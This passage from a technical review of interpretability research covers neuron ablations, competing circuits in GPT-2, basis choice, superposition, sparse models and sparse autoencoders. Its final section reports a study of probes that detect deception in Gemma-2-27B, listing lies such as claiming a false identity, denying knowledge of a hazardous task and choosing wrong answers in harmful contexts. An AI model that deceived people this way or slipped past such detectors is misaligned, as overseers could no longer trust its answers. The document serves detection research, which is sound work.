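There are two reasons to be cautious about the second half of that conclusion. First, Jain and colleagues removed the directions only at the last token, so later heads could still read the description of the character from earlier tokens. Second, zeroing a whole layer destroys much that has nothing to do with sycophancy, so any other effect looks small by comparison.

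### Neurons that supply a constant

Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*, and the model correctly answered "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba" instead. The probability of "Scar" dropped to 0.24, but removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined how many neurons in a group like this are necessary. With smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, the study could test all 4,096 subsets of each group. Six of the 12 neurons had the largest measured effects when changed alone, and the other six had the next-largest effects, estimated by attribution patching. Every intervention changed neurons only at the last token of the prompt.

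In the first of two experiments, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, labelled A and B. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit difference between the right letter and the wrong one. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

Further tests seemed to confirm that the group mattered. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and the ranking of the subsets stayed nearly the same when Yavuz rephrased the questions. Zeroing the same neurons still reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the model uses these 12 neurons to recall capitals.

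But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals, the margin changed by about 1% at most, even if the right answer to the other question was the opposite letter. The activations barely differed between questions. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically deviated from their average by only 0.12. The strongest neuron was the same for all ten questions and remained the strongest when Yavuz swapped the two options.

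These neurons therefore work like a constant that the rest of the model relies on. Zeroing them does harm because zero is far from their usual value, not because it deletes information about Paris. They are needed but not specific, at least among questions of this kind. They might still carry information common to all the questions, such as that the answer should be a single letter.

Mean ablation would also have revealed this, because replacing the neurons' activations with their averages had almost no effect. Unlike in Li and Subramani's study, zero and mean ablation give completely different results here. A comparison with random neurons can't detect the problem, because it shows only that the selected neurons matter more than others, not what they matter for.

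### From Scar to Simba with four neurons

For the second experiment, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions. One asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, so the model must go from the tower to France, then to Paris. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, France, the bridge. The three models gave nearly all of the single facts correctly but combined them correctly in only 11 or 12 of the 20 cases, and they often gave the bridge as the answer.

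Yavuz selected a new group of 12 neurons for each question that a model answered correctly by a clear enough margin. Yavuz then replaced those neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step only, such as which country the tower is in. If the bridge then had a higher logit than the right answer, Yavuz counted the answer as flipped.

| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest flipping subset, median and range | Flipped questions with two separate flipping subsets |
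|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer, although Yavuz drew only one random set per question. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to flip the answer in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The last column counts questions for which either of two non-overlapping subsets could flip the answer. A researcher who found only one of these subsets might have thought it was the only group that mattered.

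However, two separate flipping subsets needn't be copies of each other. Suppose 12 neurons each reduce the margin by 1 unit. If the margin is 3.5, any four of them flip the answer, so the 12 can be divided into three groups that each suffice. If the model is more confident and the margin is 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight of the same neurons, and any two groups of eight share at least four.

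If effects add up, two non-overlapping subsets can each flip the answer only when the whole group shifts the margin by more than twice the margin's size. In the three models, the median shift was 1.5 to 1.9 times the margin, so many questions were close to that limit. The effects weren't perfectly additive, but adding the single-neuron effects and reducing the total by about a fifth predicted the subsets' effects well.

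This would explain why alternatives were rarer when the model was confident. Across the three models, 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4 had two separate flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. The difference is in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but its size is uncertain because Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results and the same questions often appear for more than one model.

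It also matters which answer the subsets are sufficient for. If changing either of two groups turns "Scar" into "Simba", the groups act as an OR gate for the wrong answer and an AND gate for the right one, which needs both groups left unchanged. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model has two independent ways of reaching "Scar".

The neurons were more specific than in the first experiment. The same subsets worked best when Yavuz rephrased a question, but on other questions the median effect of the whole group was only 0.09 to 0.18 times the margin. Patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7.

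However, part of the effect was just disruption. When Yavuz took the replacement activations from a different two-step question, which contained no information about the right bridge, the margin still fell by a median of 85% to 92%. The neurons carry information about the particular question beyond the name of the bridge.

The counts apply only to the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected. Other neurons might also flip the answer, including some that have no effect alone, which the selection would have missed. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets from the logits, without checking what the model would write. Yavuz did check this for four subsets of four neurons on the *Lion King* question in Qwen. The model wrote "Simba" each time, but all four subsets contained the same two neurons.

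### Many circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues' two circuits for the sentences about John and Mary contain 1,158 and 1,289 of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections. To find them, the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and trained a mask, with one number per connection that decides whether to keep it. Training minimised

task error + λ_s × size + λ_c × performance of the rest + λ_o × overlap with earlier circuits

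where the λs set the weight of each term. The third term favours circuits that the rest of the model can't do without. The last pushes each new search away from the connections that earlier ones selected.

The two circuits share 96 connections, about twice the roughly 46 that two random sets of the same sizes would share, although Chen and colleagues describe this 4.1% overlap as close to chance. Similar pairs of circuits for eight other tasks, most of them about grammar, overlap by 5% to 11%.

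The two circuits differ mainly in how their parts are connected. Each uses about 70% of the model's parts, and 64% of the parts used by either circuit are used by both, so the circuits are not separate groups of heads.

Chen and colleagues argue from such results that a task has no unique location in a model. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A circuit explains a task if it is small, does the task by itself, and leaves the rest of the model unable to do it.
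2. For a single task, a model contains many circuits that meet this standard and have few connections in common.
3. No connection is indispensable, because for each one there is a good circuit without it.
4. The task therefore has no single mechanism, and any circuit that researchers find is one of many.

Good evidence supports the second step. Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times and got circuits with an average of 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Three other search methods also gave varying circuits. One gave a different result when the researchers examined each layer's heads in a different order, and another did when they replaced the names in the sentences.

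Chen and colleagues also say that these circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, but their figures make it hard to see the circuits as independent mechanisms. When they removed the first circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing, although 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. If the second circuit were a complete alternative, the model should have kept working. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or other parts of the model that aren't set to zero interfere with the second circuit.

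### What the proof assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a task should have many circuits. It treats a circuit's logits as approximately the sum of one contribution from each connection the circuit keeps.

The next step is a counting argument. Let E be the number of connections, s the number that a circuit keeps, B the largest contribution any connection can make, and D the number of logits to match across all test prompts. If each logit is rounded to the nearest multiple of δ, the number of distinguishable outputs is at most

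K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more than K possible circuits with s connections, at least two must have the same rounded output. If there are far more than K, at least two such circuits must also have little overlap.

The last step uses the margin between the full model's logits for its top answer and the next. If each of the circuit's logits differs from the full model's by less than half that margin, the circuit gives the same answer.

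The proof is weakest between its last two steps. Counting shows that two circuits agree with each other, but they might agree on the wrong answers. The proof rules this out only by assuming that every circuit covered has logits close to the full model's, which is most of what needs proving. It also relies on a linear approximation around the full model. Such approximations hold for small changes, but the circuits leave out about 96% of the connections.

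The counting condition is also hard to meet. In the proof, each head and feed-forward block counts as one connection, so GPT-2 has 12 × 13 = 156 connections and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Since K is at least 2^D, D has to be smaller than 156. If only the logits of the two names have to match, the condition can therefore hold for at most 77 prompts. If all the logits have to match, it fails even for a single prompt, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

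Many circuits could still exist when the condition fails, because similar prompts give similar outputs and the experiments use a much larger set of connections. But the formula does show that uniqueness depends on how many outputs a circuit has to match, because more circuits can match a small set of outputs than a large one.

### Whether the search finds a circuit or builds one

There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 of 32,500 connections, so training a mask over them could assemble a circuit that does the task in a way the full model never does. Zeroing the other connections adds to this concern, because the remaining parts then receive inputs unlike any they received when the model was trained. Running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights would show how much the mask can achieve by itself.

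The test of success is also lenient. A circuit passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would pass half the time. It passes even if both probabilities are tiny and it would output something else.

A stricter training target makes circuits from different runs more alike. Chen and colleagues trained masks on two targets with Edge Pruning, an earlier search method. The two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuit only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when it had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for all tokens. On a task about completing descriptions of computer code, the lowest overlaps were 11% and 34%.

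Chen and colleagues reply that the stricter target probably keeps connections that shape the output as a whole rather than perform the task. That may be true, but it isn't enough to support the general conclusion. Many sets of connections can choose the right name, but matching the whole output is a more relevant test of how GPT-2 itself arrives at its output, and it allows fewer alternatives.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced Edge Pruning in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* and tested more directly whether their masks find what the model uses. They removed connections one at a time from a circuit and from the full model, and compared the damage. On all four tasks, connections that were important in the model were also important in the circuit, and the relationship was almost linear. Some connections mattered a little in the circuit but not at all in the model,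 perhaps because the circuit no longer included their backups.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried the method on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the right circuits were known. The method recovered both perfectly. This shows that a mask can find a real mechanism in a model with only two or three layers and a single intended solution, but it gives little evidence about networks in which several solutions might exist.

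### Three connections that count names

Chen and colleagues used a much smaller circuit to test the third step of their argument, that no connection is indispensable. They started from the 11 connections that recurred in their searches, which together gave more than 90% accuracy with everything else set to zero. An exhaustive search among these found a three-connection circuit with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first feed-forward block, then to a head in a late layer, and then to the output.

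This circuit sends nothing to the parts of the head that determine where it attends, so the head gives every token the same weight. Its output can therefore depend only on how often each name appears, not on the structure of the sentence. John appears twice and Mary once, so if the head lowers a name's logit each time the name appears, it lowers John's more and leaves Mary's higher. Counting names this way gives the right answer in nearly nine out of ten cases, which shows how little the task requires.

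Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, so the model usually ranked the wrong name above the right one.

Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits that avoid all three. On the full task, they found none with more than 80% accuracy. They succeeded only after splitting the sentences by whether the right answer is the first or the second name mentioned, and searching on each group separately.

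They take this as proof that the original task can be done without the three connections, but the evidence is weak because splitting the sentences makes the task much easier. If the right answer is always the first name, a circuit can copy that name without detecting which name is repeated. The new circuits may therefore do a different task.

### What different circuits have in common

Low overlap between circuits can also be due mostly to connections that hardly matter. The 11 connections that all 20 circuits share make up about 1% of an average circuit, yet connections from this core are enough to reach more than 90% accuracy. The circuits differ mostly in the other 900 or so, which raise accuracy to 99.6%. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra connections may be partly noise and that the shared ones may be "essentially indispensable".

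Twenty random sets of this size would almost never share even one connection. Other searches also find more overlap than chance would produce. Wu and Barez compared GPT-2's circuit for the whole task with its circuits for one prompt and several variants of that prompt, each with 500 connections. All of the circuits shared 66 connections, while two random sets of 500 would share only about eight on average. Some agreement was likely because the circuits came from similar scores on similar prompts, but the overlap shows that changing the names doesn't change the whole circuit.

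Circuits from different runs are even more similar when overlap isn't penalized. Two of Chen and colleagues' own circuits for the task, which differed only in the random seed, overlapped by 18.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues, whose circuits had to match the model's full output, ran their search with 12 seeds on three tasks and usually got overlaps of 50% to 70%.

Bhaskar and colleagues also found a stable core in a much larger model, CodeLlama-13B, which writes computer code and has about 3.9 million connections. They searched for the connections it needs to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True", once with an instruction in the prompt and once with worked examples. The two circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 connections and shared 653, about 1,700 times as many as expected by chance. With only the shared connections, the model was right 72.5% of the time when the prompt contained an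 instruction, compared with 82% for the full model.

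## How the choice of unit changes the result

GPT-2's two circuits for the sentences about John and Mary share most of their parts but few connections, so how similar they look depends on whether one counts parts or connections. How concentrated a signal is also depends on the choice of unit, because the same signal can occupy one unit in one description of a model and a thousand in another.

### One signal on two sets of axes

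Suppose a layer's activation is a list of 1,024 numbers. The first is +1 if the model is about to give in to the user and −1 if it isn't. The other 1,023 are independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A probe on the first number is always right, and a probe on any other does no better than chance.

Rotating the list x into a new list Rx expresses the same activation on different axes without changing any length or angle. One such rotation R has only entries of +1/32 and −1/32, so it turns the signal of ±1 on one axis into ±1/32 on each of the 1,024 new axes. The square of each new value is 1/1,024, so the squares add up to 1, the square of the original signal.

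| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of the squared signal on one axis | 100% | 0.1% |
| Axes needed to reach 80% | 1 | 820 |
| Effective number of axes | 1 | 1,024 |
| Gini index | 0.999 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the best probe on one axis | 100% | 51% |
| Accuracy of the best linear probe on all axes | 100% | 100% |

A probe on all axes loses no accuracy under a rotation R because its weights can rotate too, and (Rw)·(Rx) equals w·x. An L2 penalty also stays the same, since Rw has the same length as w. But an L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and that sum can change. If R spreads a single weight of 1 evenly over 1,024 axes, each new weight has size 1/32 and the sum rises from 1 to 32. Selection with an L1 probe, the method used to find the hallucination neurons, therefore depends on the choice of axes.

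A linear probe reads a single direction, so one can always choose axes that put its whole signal on one of them. Finding that one unit carries the signal is therefore interesting only if that unit is one of the model's own and there is a reason to prefer the model's units to others.

### What makes a basis privileged

A set of axes is called a privileged basis if the architecture singles it out in a way that makes features more likely to line up with it. The coordinates of the residual stream in a Llama model are not a privileged basis. Every head and feed-forward block reads from and writes to the stream through matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting all these matrices to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged. This holds even with the normalisation step, because it rescales the vector by its length, which a rotation preserves. Training may still favour some coordinates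 a little, since common optimisers such as Adam adjust the size of each weight's update separately.

Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, two ReLU neurons with inputs 1 and −1 output 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees turns them into √2 and 0. ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating them back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Adjusting the surrounding matrices therefore cannot, in general, compensate for the rotation.

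This gives neuron activations a claim that residual-stream coordinates lack. It doesn't guarantee that each neuron stands for one thing.

### More features than neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features, or properties of the input, than they have neurons, so features must share neurons.

Suppose four neurons represent six features, and each feature activates a different pair:

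| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

If only one feature is present at a time, the active pair of neurons identifies it. No single neuron is enough, because neuron 1, for example, is active for A, B and C. When two features are present together, even the full set of active neurons may not identify them, since A and F together activate all four neurons, and so do B and E.

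If a model stores features in superposition, each feature's signal is divided among several neurons, so a ranking of neurons should be flatter than a ranking of the underlying features. The same neurons should also rank highly for unrelated behaviours, because ablating one neuron damages every feature it helps represent.

For these reasons, many researchers switched from neurons to the learned features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as their units. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. If superposition makes neurons a poor unit, circuits built from SAE features should be much smaller than those built from neurons.

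### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to choose the right form of a verb, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence templates, they scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether a noun was singular or plural, then tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They ablated units by replacing their activations with averages, and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms.

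A feed-forward block can be divided into the activations of its neurons or the coordinates of its output. In one comparison, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

The rotation example suggests that this happens because a neuron's output vector typically has nonzero entries in nearly every coordinate, so one important neuron becomes thousands of slightly important coordinates. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with SAE features used the outputs as their baseline, so the features were compared with arbitrary axes.

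The choice of unit also affected where the signal seemed to be. The highest-scoring output coordinates were heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread much more evenly through the model.

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features at this point. The scores came from integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope of the logit difference at several points between an activation's values on the two sentences. Arora and colleagues then switched to a method called RelP, which works as follows:

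1. Run the model normally on a sentence.
2. Fix the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the curved part of SiLU at the values they had in that run.
3. Calculate how steeply the logit difference changes with each activation in this simplified model.
4. Multiply that slope by the difference between the activation's values on the two sentences.

Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but multiplying each number by its slope and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. RelP halves the slopes at these multiplications so that the contributions add up to 12. It takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study.

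When neurons were ranked with RelP, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in the original model, comparable to SAE features. The model and its neurons hadn't changed, so part of the earlier gap came from a poor ranking.

The figure of 200 counts a neuron once for each token position where it is used. For example, neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears three times in a larger circuit for the secretaries template, at the subject, the preposition and the last noun. A six-token prompt has about 2.75 million combinations of neuron and position, and 200 is 0.007% of them. Those 200 could include up to 0.04% of the model's neurons.

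In two Gemma 2 models, activations again gave much smaller circuits than outputs and came close to SAE features. The pattern also held in Llama when the scoring used only one sentence from each pair, and when the test used zero ablation.

### Small circuits that are still hard to read

These results are strong evidence against the older belief that neurons are too entangled to form small circuits, but they don't refute superposition. In the example with six features, every feature has a circuit of two neurons, even though every neuron serves three features. A better test of superposition would be to check whether the neurons for subject-verb agreement also appear in circuits for unrelated tasks.

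Some of the neurons seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things. For example, the automatically generated description of one of the higher-scoring neurons at the subject mentions production processes, which have no obvious connection to grammar. Other neurons fit the task well, such as one that responds to plural nouns in several languages.

The circuit is also much less compact if we count connections instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections among them to exceed 80% faithfulness.

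They also tried a task with an intermediate step, asking the chat version of the model for the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the method found 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of these groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of the 50 questions in the set, rescaling a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

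All of this evidence comes from narrow, templated tasks. Even the version that scored single sentences took them from the same four templates. The model may well have neurons devoted to whether a noun is plural, since this is a simple distinction that comes up constantly in training. Sycophancy can take many forms, and a set of neurons that handles one form may miss another. The circuits also contain only feed-forward neurons, and the test appears to leave the attention heads running normally. A set of 200 neurons that works may not be the only one, as the alternative circuits in GPT-2 showed.

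### Five per cent of heads and 0.01% of neurons

Earlier results included a classifier that relied on about 5% of attention heads and a hallucination probe that used 0.01% of neurons. The second signal sounds 500 times as concentrated. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the two percentages correspond to nearly the same number of units:

| | 5% of heads | 0.01% of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 51 | 46 |
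| Activation values per token | 6,528 | 46 |
| Weights | 53 million | 0.6 million |

Even without the key and value weights, which each head shares with three others, 51 heads contain nearly 100 times as many weights as 46 neurons. Selecting a head also does not identify which of its 128 output directions carry the signal.

If each of the 51 heads used only one of its 128 entries, the same finding would involve only 0.04% of the model's 131,072 head entries. But counting entries doesn't solve the problem, because they are as arbitrary as residual-stream coordinates. A head applies the same attention weights to every entry, so someone could rotate the entries and undo the rotation in the head's output matrix without changing what the head writes. Whole heads are a more natural unit because each computes its own attention pattern.

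The percentages are also on different scales, since one depends on how a classifier uses attention patterns and the other on how an L1 probe uses neuron outputs. Ablating both sets and measuring the same logit difference would put them on one scale. The heads would also need to be compared with random sets of heads, and the neurons with random sets of neurons, because ablating a random head usually changes far more of the model than ablating a random neuron.

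### Splitting attention into narrower units

He et al. replaced the attention layers of Pythia-160M with layers built from units smaller than heads, which they trained to reproduce the original layers' output. Each replacement layer has about 6,000 units instead of 12 heads, and only 64 are active on any token. Each unit writes along a single direction, as a neuron does.

About half of these units come mainly from one original head, and the rest come from two or more. The paper's main text reports that only about 25% are spread over several heads, perhaps because it doesn't count units that come from two.

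If the units are the right description, a ranking of heads wrongly merges different functions that share a head and splits single functions among several heads. For example, one unit that predicts a repeated "you" came almost equally from two heads, so each head would get only about half the credit for it.

However, both of those heads copy repeated text in general, so they might simply be doing similar work. Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard for superposition in attention. The behaviour must be hard to interpret in any one head and become clear only when several heads are viewed together. They suspect that such cases exist but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

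The number of units also depends on the design of the replacement. Luger and colleagues note that units with a single output direction split a behaviour that needs many directions, such as copying, into many pieces. The replacement for Pythia-160M has separate copying units for last names, abbreviations and the token "ve". One head that copies everything could then look like a large, scattered group of units. More than half of the units are also inactive, and including them in the total makes any percentage smaller.

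Some information is spread across several units, even when the units are this narrow. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 36 and 62, three units carry the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions, so all three units are needed to identify it.

### Models trained to have small circuits

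In one version of the superposition hypothesis, an ordinary, dense network approximates a much larger network with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to train a sparse network directly, using small transformers and Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

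They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given level of performance with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted the training data equally well. How concentrated a behaviour is therefore depends on how the model was trained, as well as on the behaviour and the model's general ability.

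Sparse weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis. Rotating the stream would replace most of the zeros in the surrounding matrices with nonzero numbers, violating the sparsity constraint used in training. Counting residual-stream coordinates therefore makes more sense in these models than in ordinary ones.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance across the tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

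A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. Its simplified diagram shows seven nodes and four connections but omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, so the circuit looks smaller than it is. The explanation still correctly predicted that long lists would cause mistakes, because the circuit averages a bracket signal over all the text so far and a long list dilutes it. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar mechanism.

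Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues don't expect them to match the leading models. Even in sparse models, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Small circuits in sparse models are therefore not evidence that dense models have equally small ones.

### When the right units can be identified

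If many descriptions fit the same activations, it is unclear whether any of them is correct. Zhou and Klindt (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Complete or Sparse*. They assume that hidden variables z, such as the presence of an animal, determine an input. A network turns the input into m activations h(z), and a linear readout predicts a label from these activations. The label depends on n′ independent combinations of the variables. The results apply to networks that predict the label as well as possible.

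| Conditions | What the activations contain |
|---|---|
| At least n′ neurons | A linear mixture of the variables |
| Fewer than n′ neurons | In general, a nonlinear distortion of them |
| As many neurons as variables, no negative values, lowest possible total activity | One variable per neuron |
| At least n′ neurons, at most k variables active at once, no confusable combinations | A linear mixture that determines every variable |

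With enough neurons, the part of the activations that the readout uses has the form Az. As in the rotation problem, good predictions don't determine the matrix A, so a linear probe can work perfectly even when individual neurons are arbitrary mixtures of the components of z.

The third row describes a complete code, with a neuron for every variable. Besides the conditions in the table, the proof requires that the variables are never negative and follow a particular kind of distribution. The neurons in Llama models can have negative activations, so the result doesn't apply to them.

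The last row describes a sparse code, which can represent more variables than there are neurons. If at most k variables are active at once, they can always be identified as long as no group of 2k or fewer variables can cancel out in the mixture. In the example with six features and four neurons, A + F − B − E = 0, so four features can cancel, but no smaller group can. A single active feature is therefore always identifiable (2k = 2), but two active at once may not be (2k = 4).

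This result shows that only one sparse solution fits once A is known. An SAE has to learn its dictionary from the activations alone, which is harder. In simulations, an unsupervised method of this kind recovered variables with an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones when only one was active at a time, and it did notably worse when more were active. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap between their theory and reality is that real data may not have a true set of sparse variables at all. The theorems therefore can't establish that an SAE's features are a language model's real units.

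### Sparse features and dense activations for detecting deception

Even if SAE features aren't the true units, they might still make a behaviour easier to detect. Moustafa, Feser and Mai tested this for deception in Gemma-2-27B in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). They trained probes on the residual stream at one layer and on 131,072 SAE features computed from it. They used 1,000 training examples sampled from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested the probes on four other kinds of lie.

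To estimate an upper limit on performance, they also trained separate probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. These probes used the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive. The table gives the AUROC of the logistic probes.

| Kind of lie | Dense | SAE | Dense, ceiling | SAE, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity when told to | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
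| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The sparse features gave no consistent advantage. The first two columns are weak evidence that the two descriptions are equally good, because neither was useful on three of the four sets. On the last set, both probes tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The ceiling probes give a better comparison, with the two descriptions scoring within 0.03 of each other on every set. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the small differences may be due to chance.

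SAE features can't contain more information than the activations they are computed from. They could still make that information easier for a linear probe to use, but that didn't happen here.

The probes could use all the features, so the results don't show whether a few features held most of the signal. Testing that would require limiting both probes to the same small number of units. The model's neurons would be a fairer baseline for such a test than residual-stream coordinates, whose axes are arbitrary.
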